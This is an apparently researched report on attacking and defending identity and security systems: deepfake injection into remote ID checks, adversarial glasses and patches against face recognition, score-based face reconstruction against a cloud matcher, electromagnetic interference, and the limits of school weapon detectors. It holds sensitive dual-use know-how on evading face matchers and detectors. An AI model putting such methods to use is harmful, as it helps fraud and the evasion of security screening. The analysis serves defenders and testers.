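Prosecutors called this the injection of false biometric data. The bank began to investigate after an internal alert led it to an account opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. This suggests that the bank's comparison of selfie and document failed, as well as its liveness check.

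Human reviewers can be the target too. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia whom they accuse of using a live face swap in video calls with a company that issues digital certificates. He allegedly held forged identity cards up to the webcam while software made his face match the photo. He made 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 people, until the swap failed for a moment and showed his own face. Police have not said how many attempts succeeded. The glitch offers little reassurance, since fraud is less likely to be reported when the software never fails.

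Face-swapping apps vary in how well their output matches the target's face. Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, compared several in her laboratory. Every frame from one app matched the target, while no frame from another did, even though its output looked convincing at a glance. Face-matching software may therefore reject a fake that convinces a person, and an attacker needs one that gets past both.

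Sellers of attack tools and sellers of defences both have reasons to exaggerate. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes a live face-swap program on sale to criminals, but relies on a threat-intelligence firm for its account of what the program can do. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a team from the vendor iProov passed mobile identity checks by injecting face swaps. The team did this in a test environment, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works against banks.

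Growth figures are even weaker evidence. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) repeats a claim by the vendor Entrust that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. Detections will rise if a vendor checks more people or improves its detector, even if the share of fraudulent applications stays the same. Without independent confirmation, the figure is best treated as marketing.

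### Can the server trust the camera?

One form of IAD examines the camera rather than the face. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a check, run in a web browser, that requests a change in the camera's resolution and frame rate. It then records what the camera reports, what it actually does and how long it takes. A physical camera usually needs time to change its settings, while a virtual one may change almost at once or report a change that has not happened. Because no single sign is reliable across many different devices, the researchers trained a model to detect attacks. They had data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of it for testing.

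| Attacks missed | Genuine sessions rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even the most lenient of these settings would reject too many genuine users if the check were used alone. If 100 of 100,000 sessions were attacks, it would catch 90 of them and reject about 14,600 genuine users, or roughly 160 for every attack it stopped. The researchers, who work for the identity-checking vendor Verigram, write that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results. They recommend using the check as one of several layers and setting it leniently, so that later checks can catch what it misses.

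They also did not test attackers who falsify the camera's responses, because they judged that this would probably take more effort than it was worth. That judgement could change if somebody sold a ready-made tool that reduced the effort.

The problem is especially hard in a browser, because a web page receives only the camera information that the browser reports, and the applicant controls the browser, the operating system and the driver. The camera's name is little help. In about three-quarters of the attack sessions, the name did not identify the virtual camera software, and in many cases someone had replaced it with an innocuous one.

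A fixed gate is easier to trust because its operator chose the camera, built it into the case and knows which device should be connected. An attacker has to open the case or get into the network, perhaps in front of a guard. But a built-in camera does not secure the whole path. Trend Micro found in 2020 that one face recognition terminal exchanged data with its server without encryption.

A phone app falls in between, because many phones contain protected hardware that even their owner cannot easily alter. Device attestation uses this hardware to prove the phone's condition. The server sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with facts about the phone, such as whether the operating system is the manufacturer's own and which app made the request. The server checks the signature against a key it trusts. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature.

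Attestation should have exposed the modified phones in the tax case if the tax system required it and rejected phones that failed. But it is reliable only if the signing key is still secret and the signed facts cover whatever the attacker changed. A phone can start up with its original software and still come under an attacker's control later.

With signed capture, the device signs the recording, so any later change breaks the signature. But if an app signs frames it received from the operating system, an attacker who has already replaced those frames will get a valid signature on a fake. Signing inside the camera would close this gap, but few applicants own a camera that can do it. Victor Mendez of the identity company Verifyo favours cryptographic signatures against deepfakes but considers IAD necessary as well, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD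 and continuous verification* (2026).

### Challenges and forensic traces

A server can also require something that a prepared video would not contain. In Schuckers's example, the user's screen shows shapes in random order, and the system checks that the camera records matching reflections from the eye. If the server picks four shapes at random from a set of eight, with repeats allowed, a video made in advance has a 1 in 4,096 (8^4) chance of showing the right sequence.

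Those odds do not apply to an attacker who can respond live, because he sees the shapes as they appear. The system then relies on the difficulty of drawing convincing reflections in moving eyes without a noticeable delay. Schuckers says this "really raises the bar", as commands to blink or turn the head once did.

Forensic analysis looks for signs that a model generated the face. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) measures how much facial recognition software's representation of a person's identity varies during a video. It may vary too much when a face swap fits one person's features badly onto another's head, or too little when the generator fails to capture complex expressions. The method needs no genuine video of the person for comparison, so it suits a bank checking a new customer.

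Such detectors depend on their training examples. Schuckers found that in most of the benchmark datasets used to train them, the fakes did not match the person they were supposed to imitate. A matcher would have rejected many of those fakes anyway, so a detector's good score on these datasets is weak evidence that it can catch fakes that the matcher would accept.

| Defence | What it assumes | If the attacker controls the device |
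|---|---|---|
| Virtual-camera detection | Fake cameras behave differently from real ones | Fails if he can falsify the camera's answers |
| Device attestation | The signing key is secret and the signed facts cover what he changed | Can expose a replaced operating system; fails if he breaks the protected hardware or changes something it does not check |
| Signed capture | Signing happens before anyone can replace the data | Fails if software under his control supplies the frames; can hold if the camera itself signs |
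| Random challenge | He cannot produce the right response in time | Can hold if the server chooses the challenge and checks the response |
| Forensic analysis | Synthetic faces leave traces that the detector recognises | Can hold if it runs on the server |

### Detect the face or authenticate its source?

At a 2026 industry summit, speakers from the vendor Yoti said that providers should examine where an image came from as generated faces become harder to tell from real ones, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to age assurance* (2026). The article adds that this may soon be the only reliable way to tell whether a face belongs to a real person. Forensic detectors depend on generators continuing to leave traces, but they work on video from any device.

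Stolen recordings provide the clearest support for Yoti's position. If malware has recorded the victim's real face, the video contains nothing synthetic, so even a perfect deepfake detector would pass it. Attestation or signed capture might still reveal that the video was not coming live from the expected camera.

The Gujarat case shows the opposite problem. A genuine camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake will correctly sign its recording of that screen. Authenticating the source forces attackers to show their fakes to the camera, where PAD has to stop them, and PAD is not yet strong enough to rely on comfortably. In the first Remote Identity Validation Rally, the median system detected only 53% of presentations of the most successful attack, according to US Department of Homeland Security figures in Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.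 A bank that insists on a trusted device will also turn away some honest customers who have only a browser or an old phone. Yoti seems right that image analysis cannot deal with injection by itself, but image analysis is still needed when the source is trusted.

The department is now extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, 21 September 2026). The rally's document test uses smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit IDs (Singal, *Inside DHS's RIVR*, 2026). In the first round, the median system detected 87% of more than 1,900 fraudulent IDs, and the median success rate for legitimate users was 79%. In the new round, vendors can also choose to test their systems on digitally generated or altered document images.

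Face deepfakes have a separate experimental track. The department will ask each vendor to contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own product detects but that others might miss. This should expose detectors that recognise only familiar generators. But the vendors' contributions will leave out any deepfake that no vendor can detect, which is the kind an attacker would most want. The department is also seeking attack data from other organisations, which could fill part of the gap.

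Applications for the deepfake track should open in December 2026, and testing will run into 2027. The plan covers detectors, datasets and methods of generating fakes. Biometric Update mentions no separate test of whether a product can tell an injected stream from a real camera's. Allgrove considers both injection attack detection (IAD) and its standardised testing immature, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*.

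## Can adversarial patterns fool face recognition in the real world?

Masks, photos and deepfakes work because they look like the target. An adversarial input, which an attacker optimises to make a model err, doesn't have to look like anyone. For example, glasses with a blotchy pattern on the frames may cause the matcher to identify the wearer as somebody else, even though a guard would still see the same person.

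### A face as a direction

When software crops a face, it also rotates and scales the picture so that points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth fall in standard positions. The feature extractor then produces the template, which in recent matchers is a vector of length one, according to *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026). The template is therefore a direction, usually in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training moves templates of the same person towards one direction and templates of different people apart. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two templates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

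Let F(*a*) be the template of the attacker's picture *a*, and δ the change he makes to it. His own reference picture is *r*, and the target's is *g*. The attacker's two possible aims are then:

Impersonation: choose δ to maximise F(*a* + δ) · F(*g*), with size(δ) ≤ ε

Evasion: choose δ to minimise F(*a* + δ) · F(*r*), with size(δ) ≤ ε

The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. The bound ε limits the change to the image, for example by keeping each pixel close to its original value. An attacker who wears the pattern on glasses or a sticker has a different bound, since he can change pixels a lot, but only the ones the glasses or sticker covers.

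With only two dimensions, every template is a point on a circle. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60°. The attacker's reference is at 0°, today's picture of him is at 45°, and the target's reference is at 135°. His similarity to his own reference is cos 45°, or 0.71, so the matcher recognises him. If a pattern turns his template by 20°, to 65°, that similarity drops to 0.42 and he evades recognition. But his similarity to the target is only cos 70°, or 0.34. To impersonate the target, he needs a turn of 30°, to 75°, which brings that similarity up to the threshold of 0.5.

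Evasion needs a smaller turn than impersonation here because today's picture was already some way from the reference. With hundreds of dimensions, the evader also has far more directions to choose from, so evasion is generally easier than impersonation.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, so he can calculate how each pixel affects the similarity score, change all the pixels slightly to move the score the way he wants, and repeat. In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) consider white-box attacks unrealistic in most cases because designers rarely publish their models' parameters. Such attacks are realistic, however, if a gate runs an open model, and they also let a tester measure the worst case.

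In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to submit pictures and read the scores. If he can't, he can try a transfer attack, optimising a pattern against a model he does have (a surrogate) in the hope that it also works on the real one. Transfer is possible because well-trained face models tend to represent people in similar ways. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, found that accurate knowledge of the model's architecture helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowledge of its training data.

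*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box attacker, who knows the matcher but not the defence protecting it. Many defences appear to work against this attacker but fail once the attacker learns about them.

### What a pattern has to survive

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a white-box model in every attempt when they could alter any pixel on a face. The average change was only 1.7 units per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, so such a small change would be lost on paper.

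They therefore moved the pattern to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the picture and could carry much stronger colours. They optimised each pattern over a set of photos of the wearer, so that it would still work when the wearer's pose or expression changed. They favoured colours that a printer can reproduce. They also favoured smooth patterns, because cameras do not capture sharp differences between neighbouring pixels well.

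The way face recognition software prepares an image can also weaken an adversarial pattern. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) studied patterns that people add digitally to their own photos to evade face search. Most of the published methods it examined had fed the matcher the whole photo or a rough crop, without aligning the face. When the same files went through realistic detection, alignment and cropping, the success rate of a standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. Alignment resamples the picture on a different grid of pixels, which weakens a finely tuned pattern. The researchers' own attack fell by only 6.9 points, from 92.9%.

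Despite these losses, alignment is not a defence, because an attacker can plan for it. When the researchers included alignment in the optimisation, evasion rates rose by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and on three models they had not used as surrogates. Digital success rates can therefore exaggerate the danger from an attacker who ignores alignment, and they are a poor guide to the danger from one who accounts for it.

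### Glasses, a forehead patch and a phone screen

Three of the researchers in the 2016 study wore their printed glasses in front of a camera, at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. They tested the glasses against two white-box networks that the team had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The wearers evaded recognition in 80% to 100% of the pictures, but the one whose training photos showed him in glasses could not fool the smaller model with the standard frames and needed larger ones to reach 80%.

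Impersonation was much less reliable. Across six pairings of wearer and target, success ranged from 16% to 100%. After the researchers added a minimum confidence threshold, two pairings still succeeded in every picture, two never did, and the others succeeded in 48% and 75%. Some people are evidently much harder to imitate than others, and an attacker who wants to open a particular door can't always choose an easy target. The rates do not apply directly to gates, because these models matched each face to a name on a fixed list, whereas a gate compares a face with one reference.

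Later work dropped the white-box assumption. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, optimised a grey forehead patch using only the scores of ArcFace, an open face recognition model. They then tested it on FaceNet, another open model, which they had not used in the optimisation. In a digital test on a public set of face photos, the patch defeated ArcFace in 80.7% of comparisons and FaceNet in 86.4%.

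Control patches showing part of another person's forehead, with no optimisation, defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of comparisons but ArcFace in only 5.7%. So the optimised pattern made a large difference against ArcFace, whereas FaceNet was already easy to confuse by covering the forehead. Much of the apparent transfer in the second figure may simply reflect this weakness in FaceNet.

Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The patch's performance outdoors is uncertain, because the paper reports results from outdoor recordings in daylight but lists indoor-only testing as a limitation. Kaznacheev and colleagues also concede that people would probably notice the patch.

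A patch's success rate per frame overstates the wearer's chance of evading a watch-list camera. The camera may capture someone in dozens of frames, and one good match is enough to identify them. If the patch worked in 65% of frames and the frames were independent, the wearer would get through ten frames unrecognised about 1.3% of the time (0.65^10). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance is higher, but it could still be well below 65%.

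In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested one deployed product, an unnamed commercial face recognition camera. They generated patterns using three open surrogate models, without access to the camera's own model, and displayed them on a phone held near the mouth. In trials with five volunteers, the two versions of the attack made the camera report the wrong identity 48% and 56% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier patch attacks shown on the same phone. They report that the camera still detected the person correctly when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, but they give no rates for these tests.

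Each volunteer had five patterns per method, and the researchers tried each pattern five times. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 patterns that each worked every time or never. If so, the 56% rate represents 14 of the 25 patterns, and the true rate could be between about 35% and 76%. The researchers did not test the manufacturer's own defences. The result shows that patterns can transfer to a commercial camera, but the test was too small to show how often they would work on another one.

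Both experiments were about evasion, which is useful at a watch-list camera but not at a locked door.

### Impersonation and deployed systems

Opening someone else's door requires impersonation, for which there is less physical evidence. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) compares three patch methods and reports impersonation rates of 4.7% for a hat, 9.1% for glasses and 26.7% for its own patch. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) notes that flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems and that anti-spoofing checks can detect them.

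The same survey describes a more serious result, in which three-dimensional adversarial surfaces got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems in physical tests. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) explains that an attacker can 3D-print such a surface and wear it on their face. The surface is then a kind of mask, so presentation attack detection (PAD) has to treat it as one.

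The highest impersonation rate against a commercial product comes from a digital attack. Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon Rekognition, a cloud service that compares two faces and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. They submitted 100 prepared faces for each target and used the scores to construct a new face. The service accepted this face as the target in 92.8% of cases at a threshold of 99, the setting that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. When they repeated an earlier method with the same number of queries, it succeeded in 0.33% of cases.

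The method works because each score reveals the angle between a known face and the unknown target. On the circle in the earlier example, one score would leave two possible positions for the target, and a second would normally identify the right one. In hundreds of dimensions, a hundred scores narrow down the target's direction enough to construct a face that the service will match to it, although they do not determine the direction completely. The constructed faces often look unlike the target to a person, even when the service reports an almost certain match.

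A strict threshold therefore offers much less protection than its false match rate (FMR) suggests if the attacker can read scores. Kim and colleagues point out that hiding the scores would block an outsider, but not an employee with access to the raw results. A gate that only opens or stays shut does not reveal scores. Kim and colleagues also uploaded their images directly instead of showing them to a camera, so the test did not involve PAD.

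An attacker without scores or a picture of the target could try a "master face", which is meant to match many people at once. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier master faces did no better than ordinary strangers' faces when the attacker had only a few attempts. A stranger's chance of being falsely matched is at most about the number of attempts times the FMR, or 1 in 2,000 for five attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

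### Interfering with the camera's electronics

An attacker can also disturb the picture after light has reached the sensor. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) held a coil carrying a radio-frequency signal close to an unmodified phone. The field interfered with the electronics that read the image sensor and produced faint moving stripes in the video, without any change to the scene in front of the lens.

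The test used one phone model and 50 faces shown on a laptop screen in place of live people. Seven matchers then compared frames from the same video. The table shows each matcher's false non-match rate (FNMR) at a nominal false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

| Matcher | FNMR without interference | FNMR with interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
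| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 (general vision model) | 0.7% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 100% is for DINOv3, a general vision model that nobody is likely to install at a gate without adapting it to faces. The 22% figure for VeriLook is more relevant, and means that the product rejected every frame for 11 of the 50 faces.

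Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the best defence is a matcher trained with ArcFace's loss function, the formula that training minimises. The two unaffected models both use it, but so does GhostFaceNet, which did slightly worse under interference. GhostFaceNet has under a million parameters, compared with 25 million and 65 million for the other two, so size could explain the difference just as well as the loss function.

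The paper also reports that interference made VGG-Face accept people as somebody else in 96% of cases at an FMR of 5%. This is hardly evidence of impersonation, because a face compared with 49 other people at that threshold would match at least one of them about 92% of the time without any interference (1 − 0.95^49, if the comparisons are independent). The realistic use of the attack is to make a camera miss someone or to put a gate out of service. The coil was never more than a few centimetres from the phone, and an attacker would find it harder to get that close to a camera inside a guarded gate.

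### Hardening the matcher

The simplest defence against impersonation is a higher threshold, but this can cause the system to reject many genuine users. In the 2016 study, one model accepted 92% of genuine users and 0.4% of ordinary impostors. Raising the threshold enough to reject all of these impostors cut genuine acceptance to 41%.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each picture and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway:

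choose the model's parameters to minimise the average of [ the largest loss(*x* + δ) over all δ with size(δ) ≤ ε ]

The search inside the brackets makes training slow. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025), a paper on recognising people across different cameras, measured 328.5 seconds for each pass through the training data with one such method, against 20.7 seconds without it. On one measure, the trained model's accuracy still fell from 87.7% on clean pictures to 55.9% under one of the attacks.

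Shapira and colleagues trained face models against realistic edits to a face's age, expression or pose, and tested them only digitally. The training improved accuracy under their own attack by up to 28.6%, compared with at most 6.0% for defences designed for other purposes. It improved accuracy by up to 46.3% under a different attack that they had not used in training. This second gain is encouraging because Kilany and Mahfouz report that adversarial training usually leaves a model vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

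Hardening a matcher may also make it less accurate on ordinary faces, because a model that learns to ignore every change up to a certain size may ignore equally small differences between two people. Operators should therefore ask for the hardened model's false match and false non-match rates, since the original model's rates no longer apply.

Another approach is to clean the picture before it reaches the matcher, for example by compressing it, blurring it or rebuilding it with a generative model. Shapira and colleagues found that one such method, DiffPure, helped against one attack but worsened results against another. A separate detector can instead flag altered pictures, but many alterations are innocent. Where people upload their own photos, rejecting every picture with a beauty filter would turn away many legitimate users.

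Certified robustness means proving that, for a given picture, no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. One method, randomised smoothing, gets this guarantee by adding random noise to many copies of the picture and combining the results, although the noise can also hide details that distinguish one person from another. The guarantee does not cover larger changes. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes an attack that succeeded against robust face models with changes well beyond the usual bounds. Patterned glasses change a small part of the picture very strongly, so a certificate for faint changes across the whole face gives little assurance against them.

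### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most of these defences can look strong in a test that uses a fixed attack designed before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker optimises his pattern to beat the defence as well. If the system blurs every picture, he looks for a pattern that still works after blurring. If it has a detector, he looks for one that fools both the matcher and the detector.

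A white-box attacker uses the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the score, to find patterns that fool the model. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing any of these patterns. The standard attack then fails and the defence appears to work, but an attacker can still find the patterns another way, for instance by using a smooth approximation of the defence or a surrogate model.

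In research on image recognition, defences have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. In the best-known case, in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had passed their own developers' tests. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite this history and report a similar result for alignment, a processing step that weakened existing patterns until the attacker took it into account. Shapira and colleagues note that filters hinder attacks somewhat when the attacker has not allowed for them.

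The same caution applies to a promising defence in the Rekognition study. Kim and colleagues tried their attack on an open model trained by a method meant to keep it accurate at stricter thresholds, and the success rate fell to 0.13%. But they did not change their surrogate model. An attacker who trained a surrogate by the same method might regain much of the lost success rate, so until someone tests this, the 0.13% figure applies only to attackers who haven't adapted. Adding more defences of this kind may not help much if one adaptive pattern can defeat them all.

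### Would a criminal bother?

These results may still matter little in practice. *Adversarial Camouflage* observes that physical attacks often need special fabrication, equipment or optimisation for each person. A sharp photo of the target needs none of this and will usually work if PAD is weak. An adversarial pattern would also have to get past strong PAD. In remote identity checks, an attacker can inject a video instead, which requires no printing and bypasses the camera.

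The known frauds, from the Chinese tax case to the accounts at ABN AMRO, fit this view. Nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone used an optimised pattern against a matcher. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence about patterns meant for evasion, because a watch-list camera that misses someone raises no alarm and there is no victim to report the miss.

Even a new physical attack may need no optimisation. In *Ghost Attack* (2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka use a sheet of glass to lay a reflection of the target's face over the attacker's, a stage illusion from the nineteenth century. They report high impersonation rates on five open matchers, at FMRs of 1% and 5%, which are far looser than a secure gate would use. They also report that the attack evaded PAD. However, both faces were pictures on screens, and the PAD models accepted more than 93% of the supposedly genuine pictures,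 which were photographs of a laptop screen. Since the models usually failed to detect screens, one of the most common spoofs, their failure to detect the reflection is weak evidence that the attack would evade a working PAD system.

Sceptics have a strong case on impersonation at a gate with a live camera, where a pattern usually takes more work than a mask and is less certain to succeed. Their case is weaker on evasion. Someone who covers his face at a station may attract attention, and software can flag a face it cannot see properly. In the phone-screen experiment, the camera still detected a face but gave it the wrong name. Sharif and colleagues add that a person in unusual glasses can plausibly blame the failure on chance. Operators of watch-list cameras therefore have more reason than gate operators to test for adversarial patterns, and should count the people who get past unrecognised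 rather than the frames that fail to match.

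## Can weapon detectors, baggage scanners and surveillance cameras be evaded?

A weapon detector has to pick out a rare gun or knife from the phones, keys and laptops of thousands of people who carry nothing dangerous. Unlike a face gate, it has no claimed identity to check and no reference to compare against. A smuggler needs it to raise no alarm, which is the correct result for nearly everyone else.

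The detection rate is the share of real threats that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless people or bags that set it off. Lowering the score needed for an alarm makes a detector more sensitive and raises both rates.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Suppose 1,000 pupils pass through a school's detector on each of 180 days a year, and a pupil is carrying a weapon on nine of those 180,000 entries, or one in 20,000. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate would find about eight of the nine weapons and stop unarmed pupils about 18,000 times, which is about 2,200 false alarms for each weapon found.

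In general, if *p* is the share of entries with a weapon, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

Share of alarms that are real = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is this small, even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% without losing any detections would still leave about 220 false alarms for each true one.

Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns, shows the same pattern in Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland. It has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and a state inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. This can happen even if the software is not especially bad. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, and if each raised one false alarm a year, staff would receive 26 a day.

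Staff have to check every alarm, and they can cost more than the scanners. The Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease on its walk-through scanners and $250,000 a year for the security staff who run them, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over four years, the staff cost more than three times as much as the scanners. This gives operators a strong reason to lower the sensitivity, which NBC Chicago reports that users of these scanners can adjust themselves.

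If the school in the example did so, its false alarm rate might fall to 2% and its detection rate to 60%. Staff would then make 20 needless searches a day instead of 100, but the detector would miss between three and four weapons a year instead of about one. The school might not notice the drop in detection, because it would still find about five weapons a year instead of eight, and chance alone can cause a difference of that size.

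Finding fewer weapons may even look like success. Granite's spokesperson reports a strong correlation between introducing the scanners and a drop in weapons brought onto campus. The scanners may well deter people, but if the district counts only the weapons it finds, missing more of them would also make the count drop. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) cites national research that found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation. Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a weapon through, are a better check because the tester knows how many weapons were carried.

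### What each sensor can register

An X-ray scanner measures how much of a beam gets through a bag. For a single material, the strength of the beam that comes out is:

*I* = *I*₀ × e^(−μ*x*)

Here *I*₀ is the strength of the incoming beam, *x* is the thickness of the material, and μ depends on the material's density and chemical composition. The software uses these measurements to colour the picture by material, typically orange for organic substances, blue for metals and green for mixtures.

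Overlapping objects are the main difficulty. If two objects lie one behind the other and each absorbs half the beam, a quarter gets through, the same as if one object had absorbed three-quarters. A computed-tomography (CT) scanner reduces this problem by X-raying the bag from many angles and calculating a three-dimensional map, in which software can separate objects that overlap in a flat picture.

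*AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook for US airports, describes an automated system for detecting prohibited items when screening airport workers. Software first processes the two- or three-dimensional image. An object detector then looks for suspicious shapes, and a segmentation model separates them from the clutter. Classifiers trained on known threats, such as firearms, explosives and blades, score these shapes, while an outlier check looks for unusual items that match none of the known types. As with other baggage scanners, an officer checks each alarm on a screen before anyone searches the bag.

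This last step reduces false alarms but does nothing about a miss, unless officers also look at the bags that the software has passed.

Walk-through weapon detectors generate an electromagnetic field and measure how metal disturbs it. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety, an algorithm may then distinguish a weapon from a phone or a metal water bottle by its signal. Newer detectors add cameras and a trained model that analyses an object's shape, composition and position, and they mark the suspected weapon's location with a red box on a screen. How well either kind finds weapons, particularly small knives, depends on the sensitivity setting. Both kinds detect only metal, although Maryland school systems paid an average of $100,000 for a detector with AI and $17,500 for one without.

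Video analytics, the third type, searches ordinary camera footage for weapons. It cannot detect a gun in a bag or under a coat, so an attacker can evade it until he takes the gun out. At best it gives people earlier warning of an attack that has already begun, which is useful but does not do the job of a checkpoint.

In each case, the physics of the sensor limits what the model can detect. A better model can use more of the signal, but it cannot find a weapon that left no trace in it.

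### Failures without an attacker

Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner sold as an AI weapon detector, shows how far performance in use can fall short of the advertising. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused its maker, Evolv, of deceiving customers. Evolv had allegedly claimed that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The scanners were in more than 800 schools, according to StateScoop. In its complaint, the FTC called the difference between Evolv's product and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", according to the digital rights group EFF. Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that Evolv settled but denies wrongdoing. Because of the settlement, no court has tested the allegations.

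The complaint describes a school in New York State where the scanners missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone stabbed a student with it. Officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. At that rate, the school in the earlier example would stop about 500 harmless pupils every morning.

The burden of handling alarms encourages the opposite adjustment. Under both pressures, a school could gradually lower sensitivity while nothing happens, then raise it sharply after an attack. According to Gizmodo's account of the FTC's case, Evolv falsely implied that its customers could avoid this trade-off between sensitivity and alarms.

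Other evidence suggests that the missed knife was not an isolated failure. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, describes a test exercise in which the scanner detected certain pistols only 92% of the time and could not detect every knife at the sensitivity in use. NBC Chicago lists further stabbings at schools with Evolv scanners in Columbus, Ohio, and Buffalo, New York, although the knives may not have gone through a scanner. The trade publication IPVM puts false alarm rates anywhere between 5% and 60%. A school cannot rely on another site's figures unless it knows which sensitivity setting produced them.

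Nobody in these cases is known to have studied the scanner or disguised a weapon, so the results are roughly a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. If one pistol in twelve passes when nobody is trying to hide it, someone who can learn which pistols pass will get a larger share through.

The best-known camera error was a false alarm on 20 October 2025, when Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and trained reviewers cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns and handcuffed the student.

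Omnilert blamed the model's mistake on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip. If so, the detector had learned how people hold guns as well as what guns look like. That may help it find a partly hidden weapon, but it will also flag people holding other things in the same way.

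The more serious failure came after the model's error. Fifteen people received the alert, and the principal was enlarging the picture on a phone, which could have hidden the text message cancelling the alert. On 7 November, another false alert led police to search Parkville High School in the same county, according to the AI Incident Database. An attacker could provoke false alarms on purpose, either to occupy the police or to teach staff to ignore the system. Holden and colleagues warn that nuisance alarms, such as those set off by squirrels and birds, can desensitise staff to real threats.

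Airport scanners undergo more official scrutiny, but this has not always caught problems before deployment. HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA’s Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* describes an audit of CT scanners at passenger checkpoints by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had deployed 300 scanners that did not meet its own requirement for bag-processing speed. The scanners improved detection but needed an upgrade almost immediately after purchase, and the department did not assess the detection upgrade before the TSA added it.

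The audit does not show that a weapon got through. But a change to the detection software can alter which threats set off the alarm, so test results from before an upgrade may no longer apply after it. Slow scanners also create queues, which give operators another reason to prefer fewer alarms.

The simplest way to evade a detector is to enter without passing through it. Education Week (2026) reports that in April 2024 a student in Dallas walked through his school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate; police blamed human error. A year later, another student shot and wounded four people at the same school after a classmate let him in through a locked side door, so improving the detectors would not have prevented the second attack.

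### Objects that confuse an X-ray detector

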